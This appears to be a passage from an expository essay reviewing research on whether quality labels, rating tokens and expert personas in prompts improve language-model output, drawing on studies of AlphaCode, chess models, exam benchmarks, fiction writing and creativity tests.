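This equals 1 only if every reply with any chance of earning the label is certain to earn it. In the earlier hospital example, 20% of the plans in the top tenth and 1% of the others won a prize, so a request for a prize-winning plan would return one with a 14% chance of winning. That is almost five times the average chance, but a jury would still reject about six in seven such plans.

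### Asking for a correct program

Programming contests provide labels nearly free of this noise, because judges run each program on test cases. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a DeepMind system trained on human submissions to 13,328 contest problems. About 27% of the C++ submissions and 47% of the Python submissions were correct. During training, each problem began with a header that included "CORRECT SOLUTION" or "INCORRECT SOLUTION", depending on the submission's result. When the system was given a new problem to solve, the header always included "CORRECT SOLUTION".

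Fewer than 1% of the model's programs passed even the example tests printed with the problem. If the model had imitated human programmers perfectly, this tag would have excluded incorrect submissions, and nearly every program would have worked. The comparison with people is rough because contestants can skip problems they can't solve, but the gap is very large. The tag can make programs that resemble correct solutions more likely, but it can't supply a working method for a problem the model is unable to solve.

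The tag may have helped a version with about one billion parameters. When this version wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten, adding the tag and training the model to predict whether a program was correct together raised the share of problems solved from 6.8% to 10.6%. With a million programs per problem, the share rose only from 22.4% to 23.2%, which is within the margin of error. The researchers also changed the tag alone, after training. Removing it lowered the solve rate slightly but not significantly. Replacing it with "INCORRECT SOLUTION" lowered the solve rate when only ten submissions were allowed but not when the system could submit every program, which suggests that the wrong tag produced more programs that passed the example tests and failed the hidden ones.

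The header also contained a difficulty rating, which in the training data described the problem, not the person who solved it. A user could easily mistake "RATING: 3500" for a way to request code by an elite programmer. Prompting with a lower rating generally led to more solved problems, although high ratings did relatively better on hard problems. Because a label's meaning depends on what it accompanied in training, a high number need not mean high quality.

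Topic labels could be more useful than either, at least when they pointed to a method the model could carry out. On one problem about prime numbers, the header "number theory" led to 29 correct programs in about 2,000 attempts, compared with 9 for "brute force". A topic label acts as a hint that changes which approach the model tries, whereas "CORRECT SOLUTION" leaves the approach open.

AlphaCode was asked for a correct solution every time, and huge numbers of its programs were generated and filtered, but its results were still well inside the human range. In ten contests on the website Codeforces, 54.3% of entrants finished ahead of it on average. Its overall rating put it in the top 28% of recently active users, many of whom are presumably less committed than contest entrants.

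### Chess ratings

Chess offers a cleaner comparison because players have numerical ratings. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that Elo ratings, which rise with strength, usually range from 500 for beginners to 3000 for top professionals. A player rated 2500 is rated higher than 99.6% of players on the chess website Lichess.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that weakening a conventional chess engine doesn't make it move like people at a given level. The paper's own model, Maia, learned from human games and matched people's moves much more often. The first version used a separate model for each of nine levels. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced these with one model that takes both players' ratings as inputs, and it predicted human moves better with far fewer parameters. It could also learn from games between players of different ratings, which the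 separate models had left out. A single model can therefore learn many levels from labels, and examples of one level can help it with another.

These tests compare a model's predictions with the moves people made. Good predictions don't guarantee good results, because a player can make 39 strong moves and lose the game on the fortieth. *CHSM8* (2026) measured results directly. It started with a chess model with an Elo of 1890 and trained 14 copies further, each on the moves of one player. Ten of the players are currently among the world's best and four are historical figures. Each copy then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a chess engine.

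Twelve of the copies scored within the original model's margin of error, from 1870 to 1909. The copy trained on Wesley So's games reached 1910, and the copy trained on Nakamura's fell to 1850. The Nakamura copy lost the most strength even though it improved more than any other copy at predicting its player's unseen moves. The researchers tried to push the copies further with preference training, which teaches a model to favour some outputs over others, but their scores fell to between 1226 and 1374.

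This experiment used a separate copy for each player instead of a rating label. An Elo measured against an engine isn't exactly comparable with one earned against people, but the gap is far too large for that difference to explain. The copies picked up some of the habits of world-class players but not their strength, probably because a game record contains the moves but not the calculation behind them. An expert's report has the same limitation as training material if it leaves out most of the expert's thinking.

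### Requests at and above the top rating

The best players are also the rarest, so a label for the highest level has the fewest examples to learn from. The researchers behind Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, found that a separate token for every rating would leave too few games for each. Separate tokens would also hide the fact that a difference of 5 points means much less than a difference of 500. Allie therefore learns one "weak" and one "strong" token, both of them lists of numbers inside the model, and mixes them for a player rated k:

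e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500.

A request for 2500 uses 20% of the weak token and 80% of the strong one, and a request for 3000 uses only the strong token. Few games come from players near 3000, so the much more common games of weaker players mostly determine the strong token. A request for 3000 is therefore partly an extrapolation from lower ratings, even though 3000 is within the range of human ratings.

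The formula also accepts 3500, which makes γ −0.2 and gives the model 1.2 times the strong token minus 0.2 times the weak one. No training game included such an input, so the model might play better than anyone in its data, play as it does at 3000, or make absurd moves. Quark doesn't allow an equivalent request because it has no token above its top bin.

The quantile reading also cannot predict what happens when a user asks for a higher rating than any in the data. If nobody in the data has a rating of 3500, then P(L) is zero, P(L | x) is zero for every game in the data, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Conditioning is therefore undefined, and the result depends on how the model happens to generalise.

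A strong result from such a request wouldn't show that the label caused it either. *Transcendence* (2024) trained chess models only on games by players below a chosen maximum rating and gave them only each game's moves and result, without ratings. According to its subtitle, generative models can outperform the experts that train them. If that is right, crediting a rating label with superhuman play requires comparing the model with an unlabelled one trained on the same games.

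### What the top label costs

A label the model was trained on predicts the direction of a change much better than the level a user will get. The output comes closest to the requested level when the label depends only on the text and the model already produces such text fairly often, as with inoffensive sentences. Under those conditions, the output usually loses little fluency or variety.

In the toxicity experiment, Quark raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, from 11.3 to 12.5. Lower values usually indicate more fluent text, but human judges preferred Quark's text for fluency in 26% of comparisons and GPT-2's in 19%. The ratio of distinct two-word phrases to text length fell from 0.85 to 0.80. In the dialogue experiments, perplexity hardly changed on the retail conversations and fell on the other two sets.

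Training only on the best examples degrades the language much more. When Lu and colleagues trained on the top bin alone, the share of prompts that drew a toxic continuation fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the measure of distinct phrases dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model overfitted to the small set of texts in that bin. Dividing the pool into more bins had a similar but milder effect, with less toxicity and slightly worse language.

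Korbak and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they deleted low-scoring documents instead of marking them. In two of their three tasks, deletion reduced general ability more than any other method they tried. Models trained with good and bad markers produced somewhat less varied text than ordinary models but were slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage. On code, however, models trained with markers for tidy Python solved fewer programming exercises than ordinary models, so labeling for style somewhat reduced their ability to write working programs.

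Loss of variety matters most to users who draw many answers and keep the best. The AlphaCode researchers tested this by changing how they chose the topic labels in the header. Given 1,024 programs per problem, the one-billion-parameter model solved 13.5% of problems when each program got its own random topics and 11.9% when all programs for a problem shared one random set. Even the true topics, which contestants don't see, gave only 13.3%. The final system therefore kept "CORRECT SOLUTION" in every header and varied the topic, the difficulty rating and the programming language.

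## Expert personas and correct answers

AlphaCode's developers trained it on the words "CORRECT SOLUTION", but models have had no such training on a phrase like "You are a world-class physicist". Exams are a simple way to test whether the phrase selects better work anyway, because answers can be checked against a key.

The quantile reading predicts that an expert persona will raise accuracy considerably. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) report in *Playing Pretend* that people with a PhD in the relevant subject answer 65% of them correctly, while skilled people from other fields answer 34% correctly, even with unrestricted use of the web. If a model imitated a mixture of these two groups, and a persona raised the experts' share from 2% to 60%, as in the hospital example, the model's accuracy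 would rise from about 35% to about 53%.

### Expert personas on exam questions

AI companies recommend expert personas. In its developer guide, Google advises users to assign a role. OpenAI suggests "You are a world-class Python developer" in its materials. Basil and colleagues at the Wharton School tested the advice on four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) and two Google models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They used GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question.

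The study compared twelve prompts. One had no persona. Eight described a world-class expert with deep knowledge of a single subject: physics, chemistry, biology, engineering, law, mathematics, economics or history. The other three described a layperson with no special training, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, giving 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro. The repetition matters because a model can get a hard question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

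On GPQA, no expert persona reliably improved any of the six models, whether or not the expertise matched the question. On physics questions, the physics expert persona did not significantly beat the baseline, and neither did the mathematician or economist personas.

On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved modestly with five expert personas. The engineering expert raised its accuracy by 8.9 percentage points (confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). But the questions covered only three subjects, so at least two of the five helpful personas were experts in subjects that weren't tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain, and Basil and colleagues treat the result as peculiar to one model.

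Every prompt, including the baseline without a persona, used GPQA's default opening, which describes the model as "a very intelligent assistant". The study therefore measured the effect of adding "world-class expert" to "very intelligent". If the default opening already produces some of the improvement that a persona would, the measured effect of the persona is too small. This probably isn't the main reason the study found no gain, since an earlier study whose control prompt contained only the question also found none.

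The Wharton study's imprecision is a more serious limit. Its interval is more than 11 points wide, which is narrow enough to rule out a gain of 18 points, but the study could easily have missed a real gain of two or three. It is therefore good evidence against the large effect that the simple mixture predicts, but much weaker evidence against a small effect.

Small average effects also hide large effects on single questions. Basil and colleagues found that a persona can greatly raise a model's chance of answering one question correctly and greatly lower it on another, and that these changes mostly cancel out in the average.

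### Personas that know less

Personas with little knowledge had clearer effects. On GPQA, o4-mini did worse as a layperson, a child or a toddler, and GPT-4o did worse as a toddler. The toddler persona lowered accuracy in four of the six models, according to *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, a Knowledge at Wharton article based partly on an interview with the co-author Lennart Meincke.

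One odd result went the other way, when Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8 points on GPQA by playing the muddled child, more than Gemini 2.0 Flash gained from the engineering expert. This is a reason not to read much into a single significant result from a study with so many comparisons.

An older experiment shows how much of a model's knowledge a persona can suppress. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to take on personas of various ages and describe 196 types of car without naming them. An image-recognition program then had to match photographs to the descriptions. It identified about 4% of the cars from the two-year-old persona's descriptions and 54.9% from the twenty-year-old's.

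A persona with the wrong expertise can have a similar effect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given a persona from an unrelated field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 trials per question (about 42%), typically because the persona lacked the relevant expertise. A human economist taking a multiple-choice physics exam would presumably guess, since a blank scores nothing. The refusals therefore look more like the model following an instruction to stay in role than predicting what an economist would write.

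Even persona details that are irrelevant to the task can lower accuracy. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some of their personas contained only a name, such as Gustavo, or a favourite colour. These details significantly changed performance on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail, and in the worst cases accuracy fell by almost 30 points. Their measure takes the worst result from twelve names or six colours, so it exaggerates the typical effect, but a separate analysis also found a significant loss on average.

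Personas change results more than ordinary rewording does. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more across personas than across paraphrases for all seven models and all five datasets.

### Why the studies disagree

Some studies of expert personas report clear benefits, and part of the disagreement comes from what they compare the expert with. Salewski and colleagues gave the open model Vicuna-13B questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The model did best as an expert in the exact subject, less well as an expert in a neighbouring subject, and worst of these three as an expert in an unrelated field. They also tried neutral personas such as "student" and "average person", but never a prompt without a persona. The experiment therefore supports the claim that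 the right expert is better than the wrong one, but can't show that the right expert is better than no persona at all.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) added the missing control, which was to ask the question with no role. It tested 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on 2,410 MMLU questions, using open models from four families. No role did significantly better than the question alone, and some did worse. Expert roles in the right field scored only about 0.4 points higher than expert roles in other fields. The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons.

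Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy would rise considerably if someone could pick the best role for each question. But they calculated this by picking the role after seeing the answer key. If the 162 roles only made the model guess at random among four options, at least one guess would almost certainly be right. The more informative finding is that automatic methods for choosing a role in advance mostly did little better than picking one at random.

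Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) made both comparisons on the same models in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions that five small models answered correctly with their default prompt, with twelve personas (averaged), and with a persona matched to the subject. The last two models were trained on step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model.

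| Model | Default prompt | Average persona | Matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 35.1 | 34.4 |

Every model was less accurate with the matching expert persona. In Qwen2.5-7B and R1-Llama-8B, the loss was smaller than with an average persona, which is the pattern that would reconcile Salewski's and Zheng's results. The other three models did not show this pattern.

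The largest drops in accuracy probably don't reflect lost knowledge. With the matching expert persona, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on the social science questions, slightly below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. It may have favoured one letter, or written its answers in a form that the scoring program misread. The drops of one to three points in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and R1-Llama-8B are a safer guide to how much a persona lowers accuracy.

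However, some of the damage is ordinary bad reasoning. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, the model identified the only one of the 36 outcomes that totals less than 3 and answered 35/36. When given a mathematics expert persona, it began adding up the wrong outcomes and got nine.

Longer personas reduced accuracy more. In the main MMLU comparison, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a minimal description of the expert and to 66.3% with a long one. However, a persona called "Safety Monitor" raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a collection of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. That persona's role is to be careful about harmful requests, so the result is weak evidence of what a physicist or lawyer persona would refuse.

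Studies also differ in the content of the persona. The most favourable results in *Principled Personas* came from expert personas generated for each question. A separate model, Gemma-2-27B, chose a field for each question at one of three levels of specificity, such as history, ancient history or Minoan civilisation. Averaged over models and tasks, the two narrower levels gave significant gains, while using one expert for a whole task, such as "an expert in biology", had a positive but not significant effect. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of the tasks with middle-level experts and got significantly worse on none. Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks with the narrowest experts, twice as many as it improved on.

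A persona of this kind includes a hint about the question as well as a claim to expertise. One of the invented experts specialised in "properties of the ceiling function", which tells the model which concept is central to the question. AlphaCode's topic labels similarly suggested an approach. A prompt that named the topic without mentioning an expert might do just as well, and comparing the two would show how much of the gain comes from the persona.

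Scoring explains some of the largest reported gains. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report improvements of up to 44 points in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, a study of 20 models. The largest came from Gemma3-12B on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five options. The model scored 20.9% with a plain question, 23.2% when asked to think step by step, and 67.3% with an expert role. But the first two scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing, and without any role the same model solved 86% of a set of school mathematics problems. It very likely could do much of the algebra without the role too. The scoring program looked for the first letter that could be an answer, and the role prompt may simply have produced answers that the program read correctly.

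On the school mathematics problems, where the answer is a number, the role made little difference. It changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points compared with the better of the two ordinary prompts, among the five OpenAI models and the four open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. Khan and colleagues chose some of the roles by trying all eight on the test questions with GPT-4o-mini and keeping the best. GPT-4.1 scored 82.7% on AQuA-RAT with the role chosen this way, 80.3% with a plain question, and 68.5% with a role it picked from the task description.

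Finally, the same expert persona can improve accuracy on one set of cases and reduce it on another. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked five medical models whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. They used the records of 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, and 201 routine cases. Emergency physician and emergency nurse personas raised accuracy by about 20 points on the emergency cases but lowered it by about 10 points on the routine ones.

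Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that a persona works as a prior, a starting expectation that the model brings to each case. An emergency physician sees many emergencies, so a model that plays one may expect them too. This fits the mixture of authors well, since the model seems to take on a physician's habits along with the role. Whether those habits produce correct answers depends on the patients. An average over all cases would show only a modest gain and hide how the effect differs between patients.

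### Tests on newer models

All these exam studies used models from 2025 or earlier. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on open-ended tasks, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and four sizes of Qwen3.5. They collected real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and they rewrote each task in two versions, one with the role and one without. One task asks the model to act as a cardiologist and write a short guideline on heart failure.

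Another language model judged the accuracy of the claims in each answer, using the same checklist for both versions. With the persona, the accuracy score rose by 6 to 9 points in the Qwen3.5 models and by 4.5 points in GPT-5.4, barely changed in Llama-3.3-70B, and fell by 4.6 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6. These scores are weaker evidence than an answer key, since a judge may reward answers for sounding expert. An earlier paper, *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), gives some reason for this concern. It found that expert roles mainly change how answers read, with only small differences overall.

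Ji and colleagues checked one kind of correctness without a judge by adding to both versions some rules that a program can verify, such as a word limit, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase. The persona lowered compliance in every model, by 17 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 in GPT-5.4 and 30 in Llama-3.3-70B. So a persona can also make newer models perform worse, although these figures measure compliance with such rules rather than factual accuracy.

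### Why accuracy falls more easily than it rises

Across these studies, a persona can easily make a model do worse on an exam but rarely makes it do much better. This asymmetry follows arithmetically if the default assistant already answers as well as it can. In the earlier GPQA example, if post-training has already moved 95% of the model's probability onto the human experts and left 5% on the non-experts, the model's accuracy would be about 63.5%. A perfect expert persona would then add 1.5 percentage points, while a persona that moved all the probability to the non-experts would subtract more than 29.

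This explanation predicts that expert personas will have little effect on well-trained assistants and more on cruder ones. The Wharton results fit, and so does Zheng and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5, at both 7 and 72 billion parameters, showed no significant response to any of the 162 roles. Meincke also believes that personas matter less than people assumed when language models first came out. But in *Cognitive Enhancement*, Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four sizes of Qwen3 to answer as an expert in each question's subject. On a corrected version of MMLU, the smallest model lost 0.2 points, while the largest, with 32 billion parameters, gained 1.8. If stronger models were closer to their ceiling, the gain should have shrunk with size.

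A second possibility is that the label "expert" is only loosely tied to the quality of the work that follows it. If so, the label should help slightly, and more informative descriptions should help more. Low-knowledge personas would be much more informative, because few people who say they believe the moon is made of cheese give reliable answers.

Matching the expert to the question has small effects, which fits this account. Zheng and colleagues found an effect of 0.4 points, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues estimate gains of 0.2 points for each step closer to the right field, 0.7 for each level of education and 0.8 for each level of specialisation. The Wharton study could not have detected differences this small. The evidence on richer descriptions is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that longer personas lowered accuracy further. Zhuang and colleagues added detail about the expert in seven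 subjects where a simple persona had lowered the smallest Qwen3 model's score. The loss shrank from 9 points to 4 in anatomy and from 7 to nothing in college physics, but only business ethics and accounting ended above the baseline, by 2 points and 1 point. Some recovery was likely even without the added detail, because they had picked the subjects for their bad results.

The third explanation is that a prompt cannot supply knowledge the model lacks, although it can easily stop the model from using knowledge it has. If so, a persona should not help with questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and stronger models should gain more because they know more. The Qwen3 results fit that prediction better than they fit a ceiling. Salewski and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single model. On school macroeconomics, where Vicuna-13B scored close to chance, the persona of an expert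 in the subject did no better than personas of experts in unrelated fields.

Missing knowledge can't be the full explanation, though, because models often answer a hard question correctly on some attempts and not on others. A model that is right in 10 of 25 trials can evidently produce the answer, and a label that selected expert work should make that answer more frequent. Sorting the questions by how often a model gets them right without a persona would help separate the explanations. If knowledge is the only obstacle, a persona should help only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. If the label is weak, or the assistant is already doing its best, a persona shouldn't help on those either. The Wharton design, with 25 trials per question, is well suited to this test.

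For now, a weak label seems the best explanation for the tiny average gains, with missing knowledge limiting how large they can be. A ceiling may apply to some assistants, but the trend in Qwen3 is evidence against it as a general explanation.

None of the three explains why an expert persona in the right subject lowered accuracy in all five of Hu and colleagues' models. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall. The results on newer models complicate this idea, since a persona made them worse at following explicit instructions. Perhaps the persona competes with the rest of the prompt, so that a model answering as a cardiologist gives less weight to both the question and the rule against commas.

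## Where prompted work falls in the range of human work

Exam questions have one right answer, so they can't show how an expert persona affects work that people do at many levels of quality, such as a hospital plan or a short story. For such work, the quantile reading predicts an average percentile. If a prompt acted as a perfect q-quantilizer, its answers would be spread evenly across the top fraction q of human answers, so their average percentile would be 100 · (1 − q/2). That is the 95th percentile when q = 0.1 and still the 75th when q = 0.5.

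To test the prediction, a study needs to compare the model's output with human work on the same task and with output from the same prompt without the quality label. The second comparison is needed because an assistant's default answer may already be well above or below the human average. Studies of expert roles tend to include only the second comparison, and studies that compare models with human writers tend to include only the first.

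### What an expert role adds to an answer

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* isolated the effect of the prompt's wording, using 1,140 open-ended questions written for the study in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Some asked for advice, such as what to do about three days of chest pain that gets worse on stairs, and others asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation. GPT-4o mini answered each question with no role, with a one-line role such as "You are an expert economist", and with longer roles from a library of 38. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

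| Prompt | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.054 |
| One-line expert role | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.052 |
| Longer role, better of two selection methods | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.005 |

The one-line role raised the depth score, lowered the clarity score by almost the same amount, and didn't change accuracy. The longer roles raised depth by another 0.1 points and lowered clarity by another 0.17. Part of that second change came from the model following instructions, since the researchers had written the longer roles to encourage professional terminology. The longer roles also produced substantially longer answers, with more caveats, specialist terms and background. A judge that scores longer answers as deeper would exaggerate the gain in depth, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs may do this.

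The effect of the extra material depended on the question. The one-line role raised the average score over all six qualities very slightly on requests for advice, from 4.376 to 4.387, but lowered it on requests for an explanation, from 4.435 to 4.330. Someone asking what to do about chest pain may well want the caveats, but someone asking about inflation mostly wants an explanation they can understand.

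A label that tracks whether an answer looks expert would have exactly these effects. If the label depends only on style, it makes every answer in that style more likely by the same factor, whether or not the content is any good. Suppose 20% of hospital plans are in a specialist's style, and 30% of those would work, compared with 20% of the rest, so that 22% would work overall. A persona that raises the specialist style to 90% of answers would raise the share of workable plans only to 29%. The plans would read very differently but, as with the weak ratings discussed earlier, would be only slightly better on average.

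### Fiction against trained writers

Prompted fiction can be compared directly with fiction written by people. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used about as strong a quality label as a user could write. Their prompt asked for a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. The prompt also included 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

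Chakrabarty and colleagues gave this prompt to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. The researchers paired each of the 150 human passages with a model's passage for the same author. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged which passage in a pair was better, without knowing who or what had written either one. No writer judged their own work.

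In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages that the writers had imitated. The table gives the share of choices that went to the model.

| Question and condition | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompt only | 27% | 57% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompt only | 29% | 51% |
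| Better written, after extra training | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, after extra training | 74% | 80% |

The prompt-only figures follow from the paper's odds ratios. If readers choose the model's passage with probability p, the odds ratio is the odds of choosing the model's passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, or (p/(1 − p))². The trained writers' odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality gives p ≈ 0.27. In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. That higher figure counts majority votes of three judges, which magnify a shared preference. If each judge independently prefers the human passage 73.5% of the time, at least two of the three will do so about 83% of the time.

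The chance of beating a randomly chosen writer equals an average percentile among those writers, so the prompted passages ranked at about the 27th percentile for trained readers and the 57th for general readers. Disagreement among readers pulls such figures towards 50. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement on writing quality was 0.41 among trained readers and only 0.08 among general readers. General readers mostly explained their choices by a passage's flow and clarity, while trained readers wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

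The 27th percentile among promising writers in their twenties and thirties may still be high in the general population, since few people could produce a passable imitation of Annie Ernaux. But the prompt asked for writing like hers, and the result didn't match the work of these younger writers.

Results from Pangram, a program that detects AI text, show that the prompt was hardly selecting from these writers' range at all. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and none of the 150 human ones, so the human rate is probably below 2%. Because a q-quantilizer's density ratio is at most 1/q, it can make any set of texts, such as those Pangram flags, at most 1/q times as common as in the human work. For prompting to raise the rate to 97%, q could be at most about 0.02. If selection that severe were for quality, the prompted passages would have an average percentile of 99. Trained readers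 didn't value what set these passages apart. Part of it was clichés, which accounted for about 16% of the link between a passage's detection score and the trained readers' dislike of it.

The extra training shows that lack of ability wasn't the main obstacle, at least for GPT-4o. After training that cost a median of $81 per author, the model wrote passages that trained readers slightly preferred to the human ones and that Pangram flagged only 3% of the time. Results didn't depend on how much an author had published. The most likely explanation is that post-training had given the assistant its own style, which a modest amount of imitation training could override but 20 excerpts in a prompt could not.

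Even the retrained models were shown to beat only the 28 writers. The experiment didn't compare the quality of the models' passages with that of the famous authors' own, because readers might have recognised the originals. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better from a prompt. The experiment also didn't test a plainer prompt, such as the plot alone, so it can't show whether the famous name and the 20 excerpts improved on the models' default writing.

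### Creativity tests with thousands of people

Short creativity tests have far larger human samples. In the Divergent Association Task, a person lists ten nouns that are as different as possible. A program scores the list by the average distance in meaning between the words, which it estimates from how words occur together in ordinary text. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compares lists from 100,000 English speakers with 500 lists from each of a range of models given the standard instructions.

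GPT-4 did better than the average person. When the researchers raised its temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, its mean score reached 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. But none of the models they tested, released up to June 2025, exceeded the mean score of the top half of people. A 0.5-quantilizer over human lists would average the same score as that top half, so the best models did no better than this mild selection.

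The models also repeated the same words across lists. GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70% of its lists, and GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90%. The most common word in the human lists, "car", appeared in only 1.4%. By the same argument as for the detector, a quantilizer would need a q of 0.02 or less to raise any word from at most 1.4% of lists to 70%, and its lists would then score near the top of the human range. GPT-4 repeated "microscope" that often but scored only moderately above average.

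*Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports a similar comparison. According to an interview with two of the researchers in HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), the team collected lists from 10,000 people on four continents and 200,000 responses from models. Both groups averaged about 79, but human scores ran from about 35 to 95 while the models' scores stayed between 70 and 85, so the models produced neither the worst answers nor the best. In random samples of 1,000 words, people had used 577 different words and models had used 181.

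The same compression appears in the Alternative Uses Task, in which people think of unusual uses for everyday objects. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025), all 14 models were more creative on average than the average person, but only 0.28% of their responses reached the level of the top 10% of people. A model that imitated people at random would reach that level 10% of the time, and a 0.1-quantilizer would reach it every time. An above-average mean is therefore poor evidence that a prompt draws on the upper part of the human range, because a model can have one just by never giving a bad answer.

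Other studies put models well ahead. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models* reports that GPT-4 was more creative than 151 people on three tests of this kind. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), every model scored higher on average than people on all three tasks. For example, models produced a factually valid association between concepts 59.0% of the time, compared with 22.1% for people. Some of the disagreement comes from what the tests reward. In that study, models tended to name people and places and connect them by who wrote or studied what, whereas people connected everyday objects and feelings. A test that requires factual connections favours whoever knows more facts. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) questions whether the word-list test measures creativity in models at all, because it mainly captures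 novelty.

These tests measure the models' default level more than the effect of asking for quality. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues did vary the prompt. Every model scored lower when the prompt asked only for a list of ten words, so stating the goal clearly mattered. Telling GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to use "a strategy that relies on varying etymology" raised their scores, and telling them to rely on opposite meanings lowered them. The etymology instruction, like AlphaCode's topic labels, suggests a method rather than asking for a creative person's answer.

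In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) extended the word-list test to 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank with size. The researchers used one prompt throughout and list persona prompts among the things still to test.

### Asking for exact proportions

A user might state numbers to make "world-class" less vague. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, tested whether models can follow such numbers across many separate answers. They prompted four small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to write about people in 39 occupations, 100 times for each. They counted how often the person was a man or a woman, how often each race appeared and how often the text was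 positive, negative or neutral. In one condition, the prompt stated the proportions they wanted.

The table shows how far the results were from the target on average, in percentage points. If the target is half men and half women and the model writes about women 80% of the time, the error is 30 points.

| Model | No proportions stated | Proportions stated in the prompt | Trained labels |
|---|---|---|---|
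| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.7 | 31.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23.8 | 24.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.2 | 25.0 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.0 | 31.9 | 10.3 |

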